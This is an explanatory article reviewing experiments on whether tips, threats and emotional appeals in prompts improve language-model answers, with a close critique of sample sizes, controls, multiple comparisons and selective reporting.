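# Do threats and promised tips improve the answers of large language models? The controlled tests

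## Where the advice came from and what a fair test requires

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models, and so does Google's Gemini. The text a person gives the model is the prompt. Developers often begin it with standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Since late 2023, users have advised one another to include a promise of money or a threat in the prompt to get a better answer, though nobody pays the tip or carries out the threat. Several groups of researchers have since tested whether adding such a sentence has any effect on the answers.

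### Why an irrelevant sentence can change the answer

A model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness. That text includes the sentence about the tip, which shifts the probabilities a little even though it is irrelevant to the task. If an early word changes as a result, the model computes the rest of the reply from different text.

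Even trivial changes have this effect. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes a case in which the only change to the prompt was replacing "Answer" with "ANSWER". The model gave the same correct reply both times, but the internal pattern of influences behind it differed considerably. Sometimes accuracy changes too. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, though in older models.

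So it would be odd if a promised tip changed nothing, but the change may not be an improvement. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) offers one reason to expect a pattern: models learn from text that people wrote with feeling, so an emotional tone in the prompt may steer the reply. The paper also notes that researchers have hardly explored the mechanism.

### The $200 tip and the kidnapping threat

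The tipping advice began in late November 2023, when the programmer Theia Vogel, who posts on X as "thebes", joked about ChatGPT asking for a tip after checking some code. Another user wondered whether a tip would improve performance, and Vogel tried it. Vogel asked for the code of a simple image-recognition network, first with no mention of a tip and then with one of three sentences added. One said there would be no tip, one promised $20 "for a perfect solution", and one promised $200 on the same terms. Vogel averaged the length of five replies for each version. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reported that, compared with the plain request, replies were 11% longer with the $200 promise, 6% longer with the $20 promise and 2% shorter with the refusal to tip.

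In *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*, the journalist Cecily Mauran quotes Vogel's theory about the cause, which is that tipping probably appears alongside longer answers in the training text, for instance on bitcoin forums. Vogel had expected the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's replies, to remove this association.

These figures measure length, which is a poor stand-in for quality. A longer program may handle more cases, or it may contain more comments and more mistakes. Vogel examined the extra length and attributed it to added detail, but did not score whether the code was correct. Windows Central still ran the headline *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, although the test had not measured accuracy. Mauran was more careful and wrote that it is hard to prove that a tip buys better service.

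The test has two other weaknesses. Five replies is a very small sample, and without knowing how much length varies between replies, we can't tell whether a 6% difference is more than chance. Both tipping sentences also asked for "a perfect solution", while the no-tip sentence did not, so that phrase may explain the whole difference. Vogel never presented the test as science, but the idea spread, and researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI soon included a tip sentence in a list of 26 recommended prompting tactics.

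The best-known endorsement of threats came from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, at a live recording of the *All-In* podcast in Miami on 20 May 2025. After one of the hosts said that getting "sassy" with Gemini seemed to work, Brin replied that all models, not just Google's, "tend to do better if you threaten them", and mentioned physical violence, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. He added that people don't talk about this much because they feel weird about it, and that "historically" one would just threaten to kidnap the model. He did not name an experiment, a task or the size of the effect. Brin had worked closely on training Google's models and may well have seen such an effect, especially in older models, but his remark gives outsiders nothing to check. Researchers at the Wharton School later set out to test the claim.

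The month before, OpenAI's prompting guide *Using GPT-4.1* had given developers different advice. It describes "incentives like bribes or tips" as generally unnecessary and recommends starting without them. It adds that such devices in an old prompt could make GPT-4.1 follow the instruction too strictly. The guide gives no data on tips either.

### The comparison itself

To find out whether a tip helps, a tester needs a baseline from the same model doing the same task, with the same settings but no tip. Most people who are convinced a trick works have seen only the answers they got with it.

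A baseline alone can still mislead, because adding any sentence changes the prompt. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) measured accuracy on eleven tasks while making small changes to the prompt, such as adding a space at the start, a "Hello", a "Thank you", or a promised tip of $1 to $1,000. Averaged over all the tasks, accuracy stayed at 79% or 80% with every change. On one task, judging whether online comments were toxic, accuracy rose from 82% to 90% or 91% when a tip was promised. But it also rose to 89% when the prompt said there would be no tip, and to 91% when the question was rephrased as a statement with no mention of money. A tester with only a baseline would have attributed eight or nine points to the promised money, when it could account for only one or two.

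A fair test needs a control sentence of similar length, in the same place, that promises nothing. A refusal to tip is a useful but imperfect control because it still mentions money. A remark about the weather would be more neutral. A third kind of control is an effort instruction, which asks the model to work hard or do well without attaching a reward or penalty. If "give me a perfect solution" works as well as "$200 for a perfect solution", the offer of money adds nothing to the request.

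Essays and emails have no answer key, so a person or another model has to judge them. The judge should see the replies in random order, without knowing which prompt produced each one. Otherwise, someone who expects tips to help will tend to find that they did. The tester should also remove any mention of the tip from the replies, since it would reveal which prompt was used.

### How much chance can do

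A model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models each of 198 science questions 100 times per prompt. Answers to many questions were inconsistent even with the models' "temperature", which controls randomness, set to zero. At higher temperatures, according to *evalci* (2026), one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. A single run per condition therefore provides very little evidence.

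Some arithmetic shows how many answers it takes. Suppose a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right. A tester puts 20 questions to it with a promised tip and 20 others without. By the standard formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for tests of this kind, the 95% margin on the difference between the two scores is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.28,

or about 28 points either way. The baseline could score 14 out of 20 and the tip 18 out of 20, a gain of 20 points that would impress anybody, and the result would still be compatible with a tip that does nothing. With 200 answers per condition the margin is 9 points, and with 2,000 it is about 3. The number of answers sits under a square root, so a hundred times the work buys ten times the precision.

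### Why reruns do not replace new questions

Those 2,000 answers have to be independent, and many tests don't meet this requirement. Some reach the number by asking the model the same 20 questions 100 times. If the model answers each question the same way every time, the 2,000 answers hold no more information than the first 20, and the margin is still 28 points.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question and the choice of questions. Repeated runs average out the first but don't reduce or reveal the second. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 questions right on a 100-question true-or-false test and another gets 52. Both models give the same answers every time, so every rerun would show the same two-question gap. But a different sample of 100 questions would typically change a model's score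 by about five questions, so the gap is no evidence that the second model is better.

Miller, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, calculated how small a difference a test with 198 questions can detect. GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions that Meincke and colleagues used, is the same size. Under plausible assumptions, and with one run per question in each condition, the smallest difference that the test would detect four times out of five is 13.2 points. Ten runs per question lower that to 7.5 points. More runs add little, since by the same formula an infinite number would still leave it at about 6.6. Detecting a 3-point effect requires about 1,000 different questions.

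Testers who treat every rerun as independent evidence get error bars that are too small. The problem is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which means the correct ones are roughly twice as large.

Testers can easily improve a test by using the same questions in both conditions and comparing the results question by question, which is called a paired comparison. Hard questions are hard with or without a tip, so most of the noise from the choice of questions cancels. Wang calculates the effect for a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) of 164 programming problems. Two models must differ by about 11 points to count as different in an unpaired test, by 8 in a paired one, and by only 2 to 4 if the tester also averages over many runs.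 One model under two prompts should be an even closer match than two models, so these methods should help tests of tips and threats at least as much.

Prompt wording can still have real effects on single questions. Meincke and colleagues compared prompts that began "Please answer the following question" with ones that began "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between the two on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 runs on each side, gaps that wide are not due to chance. Over the whole set of questions, the differences cancelled out. This may explain much of the folklore, because a user who tries a trick on one stubborn problem can see a real, even repeatable, improvement without learning whether the trick will help on the next problem.

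### Twenty useless wordings

Researchers usually call a difference "significant" at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If someone tests 20 different threats and tips, all useless, each has a 95% chance of showing no significant difference. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 show none is 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36%. There is therefore a 64% chance that at least one useless wording will appear to work, and people will post about that wording rather than the ones that failed.

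If the tester also compares the wordings with one another, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of wordings. Ten prompts, for example, make 45 pairs. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so that with 20 comparisons a result needs a p-value below 0.0025 (0.25%). In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke and colleagues made 18 comparisons between wordings, excluding those that involved the formatting instruction. One was significant, in favour of "Please" over "I order" on the smaller model, but chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18. Its p-value of 0.006 was above the corrected threshold of 0.0028.

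### When a test finds nothing

The opposite mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". In the same study, GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini by 6.6 points, counting the questions that each model got right in a majority of runs. The difference was not significant, because the 95% interval ran from −1.5 to 14.6 and so included zero. This doesn't show that the two models are equally good. The data are consistent with no gap, but they fit a 14-point lead for GPT-4o as well as they fit a 1-point lead for GPT-4o mini.

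Another null result from the same pages is much more informative. When a question counted as correct only if GPT-4o got it right in all 100 runs, "Please" and "I order" differed by 0 points, with an interval from −4 to 4, which rules out any large effect on that measure. To claim that a difference is small, a tester has to choose a range they consider negligible before seeing the data, and the whole interval has to fit inside it. Statisticians call this an equivalence test.

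A null result is also more credible if the experiment has been shown to detect real effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a design that combines an equivalence test with two checks, one comparison with no effect to find and one with a known effect. Meincke and colleagues had something close to the known-effect check. When they removed the instruction on how to format the answer, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 points, with an interval from 4.0 to 13.6. Their experiment could therefore detect an effect of that size from a change in wording, and it found no such effect from politeness on the same measure.

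## Tests that judged the quality of writing

Vogel had measured only the length of the replies. Within weeks, Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023), in *Principled Instructions Are All You Need*, tested 26 "principles" for writing prompts by having people judge whether the replies got better. Principle 6 is to add "I'm going to tip $xxx for a better solution!", and principle 10 is to include the phrase "You will be penalized". Most of the others are ordinary, such as naming the intended audience or giving examples.

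### Nine questions out of twenty

For each principle, the researchers chose 20 questions and asked each one twice, once plainly and once with the principle applied. They collected one reply to each version, and human raters compared the two. The researchers tested seven models, from small versions of Meta's LLaMA to GPT-4.

"Principled Instructions Are All You Need for Questioning LLaMA-1/2, GPT-3 ..." reports that GPT-4's answers improved by 57.7% in quality and 36.4% in accuracy. These are averages over all of the paper's prompting principles, so they don't estimate the effect of a tip. Some of the principles also change what the user is asking for. In one published example, the improved prompt adds a request for "differing viewpoints" on climate change, and GPT-4 includes them.

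Search Engine Journal singled out the tip and reported an improvement of up to 45%. That number matches the paper's results for individual principles, which appear in a colour-coded grid. PromptHub, a company that makes tools for writing prompts, lists the GPT-4 values as text in its guide *prompt engineering principles for 2024*. The tip and the threat of a penalty both scored 45, below the average of 57.7 for all 26 principles. Sixteen of the other principles scored higher than 45.

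But 45% does not mean that the answers were 45% better. Every value in the list is a multiple of five, as it would be if someone had counted questions out of 20. Bsharat and colleagues also write that principle 14, which scored 100 on GPT-4, improved every question. So the tip most likely led to a better answer on 9 questions out of 20. By the usual formula, the 95% margin on that share is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.22,

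which puts the true share anywhere between 23% and 67%.

The score also doesn't show how many of the other 11 answers got worse. If none did, the tip looks good, because a fair coin lands heads nine times in a row only once in 512 tries. If all 11 did, the tip was slightly harmful. The score for dropping "please" and "thank you" suggests that some of the 11 were ties, which would favour the tip. That score was only 5, or one question in 20, so unless dropping the words made the other 19 answers worse, the raters must have judged many pairs equal. They may have done the same with the tip. However, each principle had its own 20 questions, so the two scores can only be compared roughly.

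Two other features of the design weaken the evidence that the tip improves answers. The researchers don't mention hiding from the raters which prompt produced each reply, so the raters' expectations may have swayed them. The tip sentence offers money but also asks for "a better solution", and the paper's opening illustration combines the tip with principle 5, which asks for a simple explanation.

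Bsharat and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited selection of questions, that other assessors might have reached different results, and that models with a different architecture might respond differently. They also expect the principles to help less with very complex or specialised questions.

### Stories of exactly 200 characters

In February 2024 the data scientist Max Woolf tried a task that needed no judge. He already suspected that incentives worked, because in March 2023 he had added "or you will DIE" to the system prompt of a chatbot that had to follow a long list of rules, and the chatbot then followed them perfectly. But he knew how easy it is to credit a small change when something suddenly starts working.

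Woolf asked GPT-3.5 for stories about AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball that were exactly 200 characters long. This is hard for a model because it produces tokens of varying length and can't easily count characters. He generated 100 stories without an incentive and 100 with each incentive added to the system prompt. The promises ranged from a $500 tip to world peace, and the threats ranged from a $500 fine to death. He tested the death threat in both lower case and capitals.

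Woolf scored each group by its mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between each story's length and 200 characters. A story of 250 characters scores 2,500 and one of 300 scores 10,000, so a few very long stories can decide the result. One story of 600 characters adds 1,600 to the average for its group of 100, as much as if every story had missed by 40 characters. Woolf's groups did contain such overlong stories.

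To check whether an incentive had changed the lengths, he used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test takes a length, say 210 characters, and finds the share of stories in each group that are that length or shorter. If the share is 50% for the baseline and 60% with a tip, the gap is 10 points. The test repeats this for every length and keeps the widest gap. With 100 stories in each group, chance alone produces a widest gap of about 19 points or more only 5% of the time, so a widest gap of 10 points would be weak evidence that the tip had an effect. The test can detect any kind of difference in the lengths, including a change for the worse.

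Some incentives looked effective. The $500 tip, the $100,000 bonus and world peace, which did best of the promises, all had a lower error than the baseline. But the $1,000 tip produced a higher average length because of some very long stories, which is hard to explain if the money is what matters. Most p-values were very high. A few were below 0.05, but chance alone would produce about one such value among 18 incentives, and Woolf did not treat them as strong evidence.

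He then combined the nine promises with the nine threats. With the option of leaving out either, this gave 100 combinations, and he generated 30 stories for each. The best result among 100 combinations is always partly due to luck, so he generated 200 stories for each of the top six. All six still had a low error and an average close to 200 characters, which is the best sign in his data that incentives had some effect. The best combination overall was the promise of true love with the threat of being abandoned by all your friends.

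Woolf's second experiment measured quality, so it needed a judge. For each of the 100 combinations, GPT-4 wrote one short news article about kittens playing beach volleyball with Taylor Swift. Woolf then had GPT-4 play the editor-in-chief of *The New York Times* and answer yes or no when asked if each article was good enough to print without edits. The article's score was the probability that GPT-4 assigned to "Yes".

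This time he found no pattern. The best article scored 95 out of 100, and its prompt combined a promise to make the model's mother proud with a threat that the model would lose its job. Both incentives had done poorly in the first experiment. Another top article came from the prompt with no incentive. One article is too few to judge a single combination, but each promise appeared in ten articles, so a strong effect should have shown up.

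Woolf called the overall result inconclusive, though he still thought tips and threats could have some effect. His own threats were mostly jokes. He pointed out that someone could instead base threats on the social harms that developers train models to avoid, but he refused to test such threats or explain how to do it.

### Ten prefixes and 1,305 tasks

Human readers can notice when a fluent answer doesn't address the question, but reading takes time and readers disagree. A model can judge thousands of answers by the same instructions, although it may have its own biases. Two larger experiments from 2026 used models as judges.

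In the first test, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, gave 1,305 tasks to five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small models from Meta (Llama 3.1) and Mistral. The tasks ranged from writing a mystery story to counting to a billion. Each model did every task once without a prefix and once with each of ten prefixes, short texts placed before the task. One prefix promised a $1,000 reward for success. Others threatened a punishment or a loss of money, or appealed to guilt or a sense of purpose. Two were meant to discourage the model, for example by telling it there was "no point in trying hard".

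In separate sessions, the models also rated from 1 to 100 how motivated they were to do each task. The researchers treat this rating as behaviour and don't claim that the models feel anything. GPT-4o then marked the answers from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including quality, completeness and creativity. The table gives the averages over all five models, from highest mark to lowest.

| Prefix | Reported motivation (1–100) | Judged performance (1–7) | Length in tokens |
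|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 | 534 |
| Purpose | 85.1 | 5.34 | 549 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 521 |
| Guilt | 82.3 | 5.33 | 524 |
| Promised money | 82.4 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Threatened loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Futility | 68.1 | 5.16 | 465 |
| Legacy | 79.2 | 5.15 | 412 |
| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.00 | 381 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 411 |

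The promise of $1,000 raised the motivation rating by 7 points but lowered the mark by 0.19. The mark fell in all five models, and each drop was statistically significant. The threat of punishment lowered the mark more than telling the model that the task was meaningless. Much of that drop came from Llama 3.1, whose mark fell from 5.28 to 3.75, but the other four models also did worse.

No prefix had a higher average mark than the baseline. Eight of the ten prefixes aimed to motivate. Among the 40 pairings of a model with one of these eight, only Gemini with the competition prefix scored significantly higher than it did without a prefix, and the gain was 0.07.

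None of the five models scored higher with the threatened loss than with no prefix. GPT-4o, for example, scored 5.77 with no prefix, 5.64 with the threatened loss and 5.48 with the promised gain. Nahum and colleagues instead emphasise the difference between the two prefixes. They write that the threatened loss increased performance more than the promised gain in every model except Llama, much as people tend to be more sensitive to losses than to gains. Their claim doesn't hold for Gemini, which scored slightly higher with the promised gain.

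The same data show that length can be a misleading measure of quality. The threatened loss made GPT-4o's replies 17% longer, a bigger increase than Vogel saw with the $200 tip, but their score fell.

Models tended to do better on tasks for which they reported higher motivation, with average correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. However, the prefixes raised the motivation ratings without improving the work. Models may give high ratings to tasks they can do, and the set included physical tasks that no chatbot can carry out.

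The experiment doesn't establish that promising money makes answers worse, because it had no neutral prefix as a control. Nearly every prefix lowered the mark, so the cause may be any extra text before the task, whatever it offers. The researchers also capped replies at 1,000 tokens. Gemini's replies averaged 830 tokens with the promised money, up from 761, so more of them may have been cut off. The cap can't explain the result for GPT-4o, whose replies got shorter.

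Another weakness is that GPT-4o judged its own answers along with those of the other models, although a bias towards its own style should largely cancel out when one model's answers are compared under two prompts. The researchers chose GPT-4o because Gemini gave too many top marks in trial runs. The seven criteria also provide less separate information than their number suggests, because the marks for quality and completeness were closely correlated (0.92).

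### Writing for a cause

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first tested which outcomes each model would choose, because a model has no obvious use for $1,000. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to make thousands of choices between two outcomes. The outcomes included saving 60 giant pandas, saving a single cockroach and passing certain laws. From these choices they calculated a score for each outcome. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the model is to pick the outcome with the higher score. The scores correctly predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had left out of the calculation.

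The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the text won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for one in the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders, since judges can favour whichever text comes first. They could also declare a tie.

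Of the 8,400 comparisons, 3,865 produced a winner and the rest were ties. Among those with a winner, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2%, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. Even at the top of that interval, the advantage would be small. No model showed a reliable advantage on any of the four kinds of writing.

This result alone could mean that the judges can't recognise better writing, or that the models were already writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman checked both possibilities with an effort instruction. This time both prompts offered the same outcome, funding for a treatment programme at a children's hospital, but one ended with an appeal that stressed the importance of the competition and the need to do well. The text written with the appeal won 76.8% of the decided comparisons, with an interval from 71.8% to 81.8%. The advantage was reliable in 25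 of the 28 combinations of model and task. So the models had room to improve, and the judges could detect the improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman also compared the preferred outcomes with the hospital prompt without the appeal, which the effort instruction had beaten easily. The texts written for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time, no better than chance. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help, and a larger gap between the two outcomes' scores didn't make a win reliably more likely.

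The 76.8% win rate may partly reflect length, since the judges tended to prefer longer texts and the effort instruction added about 17 words to the average essay and 66 to the average incident report. But length probably doesn't explain all of it. After adjusting for length, a separate model still found deeper arguments in the essays and more concrete follow-up actions in the reports. The effort instruction also won 61.8% of the time on translations, which leave little room for padding.

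Two comparisons show that other wording can affect quality. Telling a model that it was "world-class" at the task, rather than "skilled", produced the better text 61.2% of the time. Although a preferred outcome did not improve the writing, a harmful one could make it worse. When the prompt said that winning would fund something harmful, the text won only 40.5% of the time against text written with no stated outcome, even after the researchers had removed refusals.

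These outcomes were causes that a sponsor would fund, and nobody offered the models a tip or threatened them. The experiment is therefore evidence against one explanation of why tips might work, that a model works better when the reward is something it would choose. It doesn't test Vogel's explanation, that talk of tips appears next to longer answers in the training text. That explanation doesn't require the model to have preferences. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

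Their effort instruction, however, makes it more plausible that any improvement in the early tests came from asking for "a perfect solution" or "a better solution" rather than from the money.

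## The Wharton report and other tests of promised pay on scored questions

When questions have known answers, testers can score replies against an answer key without a judge. A reply gets no extra credit for being longer or more confident. This makes large tests of tips and threats much easier, though only on tasks that have a right answer.

### The first scored test of tips

Within weeks of Vogel's post, Salinas and Morstatter ran such a test for *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*. They added sentences such as "I'm going to tip $10 for a perfect response!" to 11,000 questions from eleven tasks. ChatGPT's average accuracy barely changed. They also tested three sizes of Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt also asked for a fixed answer format.

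| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B (smallest) | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B (largest) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| Refusal to tip | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 tip | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $10 tip | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $100 tip | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

The smallest model gained 11 points when promised $10, but without a tip it did no better than random guessing, which would score about 42% because eight of the eleven tasks had only two possible answers. The largest Llama model did worse with every tip, and the loss grew with the amount, reaching 8 points at $1,000. With this many questions, the standard formula gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points for the difference between two scores, so either result is unlikely to be due to chance.

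In late 2023, a tip could considerably change some models' accuracy. It helped the smallest Llama and hurt the largest, so a tester who tried only one of them could have recommended or advised against tipping depending on which it was.

### Five models and eight added texts

In August 2025 Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick, Lilach Mollick and Dan Shapiro published *Prompting Science Report 3*, the Wharton School's test of tips and of Brin's claim about threats. This account is second-hand and takes its details from Search Engine Journal's *Researchers Test If Sergey Brin’s Threat Prompts Improve AI Accuracy*. A shorter Ukranews article, *ChatGPT is no longer afraid of your threats*, describes the same overall result.

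The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash on two benchmarks, using the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. They asked each model every question 25 times with each prompt. One prompt contained only the question, and the other eight added text to it.

Two of the added texts promised a tip for a correct answer, one of $1,000 and one of a trillion dollars. Three were threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy if the answer was wrong. A fourth threat was an email from "Dan" to "Ethan" saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Another text was an emotional appeal, "This is very important to my career!" The last and longest told the model that it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and that its predecessor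 had been killed for not checking its work. It then offered $1 billion for doing a good job.

None of these prompts consistently improved performance. The researchers concluded that threats and offers of payment are "not an effective strategy" for raising scores on difficult academic benchmarks. They called the similar results across models and benchmarks "reasonably strong evidence" for this.

That agreement matters because a test of a single model could easily miss a gain of a point or two. By Miller's formula, 198 questions with 25 runs each can reliably detect a difference of about 7 points between two models, and perhaps a somewhat smaller one between two prompts.

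The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only some of the available models and certain threats and payments, and that academic benchmarks may not reflect everyday use. The cancer text combines a reward, a threat, a role and an appeal to sympathy, so these could have cancelled each other out. The experiment tested each model at only one point in time, so it can't show that chatbots used to respond to threats and rewards, as Ukranews implies by writing that they "no longer" do.

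### Picking the best wording afterwards

The added texts had large effects on some individual questions that do not show in the averages. According to Search Engine Journal, they raised accuracy by up to 36% on some questions and lowered it by up to 35% on others, presumably in percentage points. The researchers could not predict which text would help on which question, but they still thought trying several prompts on a specific problem might be worthwhile.

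Chance alone can produce swings of this size. If a model gets a question right half the time and is asked it 25 times with each of two equally effective prompts, the second prompt will beat the first by at least nine correct answers, or 36 percentage points, about once in 130 tries. The Wharton experiment tested eight added texts on 298 questions and five models, which makes 11,920 comparisons with the plain question. If only a tenth of them involved questions like this one, chance would produce about nine gains of at least 36 points and nine equally large losses.

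Some of the swings may be real, like the 61-point gap on one question in the same team's first report. But with 25 runs instead of 100, and thousands of comparisons, a 36-point gain on one question is weak evidence that the wording caused it.

Now suppose a tester picks the best of the eight texts for that question after seeing the results. Even if none of them has any effect, each score will typically miss the true 50% by about 10 points, and the highest of the eight will average about 64%, so the tester will report a gain of about 14 points. Repeating this for hundreds of questions doesn't average out the errors, because every choice favours scores that are high by chance. If the tester runs the chosen texts again, the gain disappears.

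A wording that helps on one question is of little use if the tester needed the answer key to find it, because a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which wording produced the right one. Taking the most common answer across wordings doesn't require the key, but when Salinas and Morstatter tried this with their five tipping sentences, ChatGPT scored 78.8%, against 78.6% with no added sentence.

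A fair test has to choose the wording by a rule and then check that rule on new questions. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* describes such a test for sentences that express the user's mood, such as anger, fear or happiness. When the researchers put the same emotion before every question, accuracy usually changed little across three models and six benchmarks. They then trained a small program on questions with known answers to predict which of six emotions would suit a question, and tested it on questions it had not seen. Its choices brought more reliable gains than no emotion or the average fixed one. The differences between questions may therefore be partly predictable, at least for emotional tone. But finding the pattern took a set of training questions and a trial of all six emotions on each, which a user adding a threat to a single hard problem would not have.

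### How a small gain became 115%

A well-known claim about emotional appeals shows how much this kind of selection can inflate a result. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added eleven appeals to prompts for 45 tasks and tested six models. One appeal was the sentence about "my career" that the Wharton team later used. The paper reported a relative improvement of 8% on a set of simpler tasks and 115% on 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

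The BIG-Bench score is 0 for random guessing and 100 for a human expert. The researchers started from two sets of prompts, one written by people and one generated by a program, and their table gives these averages over the six models:

| Prompts | No appeal | Average of eleven appeals | Best appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| Generated by a program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

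With the best appeal, the score rises by 17% in the first row and 213% in the second, an average of 115%. The same calculation on the simpler tasks gives 8%, so both headline figures appear to be based on the best of eleven wordings, chosen after the results were in. A starting score close to zero also accounts for much of the 115%, since the 213% rise is only 5 points on a 100-point scale.

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the improvement by averaging all eleven appeals. They got 4.42% for BIG-Bench and 2.58% for all the benchmarks together, which matches the scores for the prompts written by people. Including the program's prompts in the same way raises the overall figure to 3.6%, or less than 2 points on a score of 50.

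They also tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on 750 questions that they had checked by hand. For each question they drew one of the original appeals at random, leaving out "Are you sure?" because models tend to answer it instead of doing the task. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.74). The experiment could detect some effects of wording, since stating the task twice significantly improved the two Llama 3 models.

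This second result doesn't prove that Li and colleagues' models failed to benefit, because Vaugrante and colleagues used different questions and mostly newer models. They also found no average benefit from "Let's think step by step", which had brought large gains in earlier models. The recalculation is stronger evidence against the 115% figure because it uses Li and colleagues' own numbers.

### Fifty cents per correct answer

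The most precise test of promised pay comes from economists, who often measure how hard people work by paying them for each correct answer on dull tasks, such as adding numbers or counting zeros in a table. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) asked whether participants in online studies could hand such tasks to a model. They registered their plan in advance and tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks, with 20 runs per task.

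They also compared five prompts. One was neutral, one said there was no pay, and one promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer. The other two repeated the no-pay and bonus prompts but told the model that it was a human participant. The no-pay prompt is the control for the bonus prompt, since it also has a sentence about money at the same point. Each prompt produced 3,680 answers.

Average accuracy was 68.5% with the neutral prompt, 68.1% with no pay, and 68.6% with the bonus and with each of the two "human participant" prompts.

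The difference between pay and no pay is about half a point. In Belotti and colleagues' statistical model, its standard error is about 1.6 times as large as the difference itself, or 0.8 points. The 95% interval is therefore roughly

0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.8,

which runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2. The test rules out an average gain of much more than 2 points for these models and tasks.

That limit is looser for the harder tasks. On four of the eight tasks, the models already got 90% to 100% right with the neutral prompt, so pay could hardly improve the score. The other four included small Sudoku puzzles, which the models solved 25% of the time. If pay helped only on those four, an overall gain of 2 points would mean a gain of 4 points on them.

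Gains in some models can also cancel out losses in others when results are averaged. For most model-task pairs, scores with and without pay differed by no more than two answers out of 20. Different pairs seemed to benefit under the ordinary prompts than under the "human participant" prompts, as one would expect if the differences were noise.

A cap on length may have hidden some benefit of promised pay. The researchers allowed each reply 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning before the answer, and counted longer replies as wrong. A model that reasoned longer about a Sudoku because it was promised money could run out of tokens and be marked wrong.

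The paper also contains several p-values above 1, including one of 1.08, which is impossible because a p-value is a probability. The averages and standard errors look consistent with each other, and the null result follows from them without the p-values. For example, the bonus prompt differs from the neutral one by 0.07 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.94 instead of the 1.04 in the table.

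### Whether a model has effort to spare

Belotti and colleagues explain their result by saying that models "have no effort margin to adjust". They say each query sets off a fixed computation that doesn't depend on any mention of money in the prompt, so a model's effort is always at its maximum.

This is at best half right. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, but the prompt affects how many tokens it produces. In the experiment itself, the researchers set "reasoning effort", which controls how much a model reasons before answering, to high for the models that had the setting. In Nahum and colleagues' experiment, telling models that a task was meaningless made their replies substantially shorter and lowered their marks. Zhou and Ackerman's effort instruction produced clearly better writing, which would be impossible if models always did their best.

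A likelier explanation is that the promise added little to the existing prompts and settings. All five prompts, including the neutral one, told the model to solve each task "as accurately as possible", and the reasoning setting was already high. If tips work mainly as a way of asking for good work, the promise only repeated a request that was already in the prompt.

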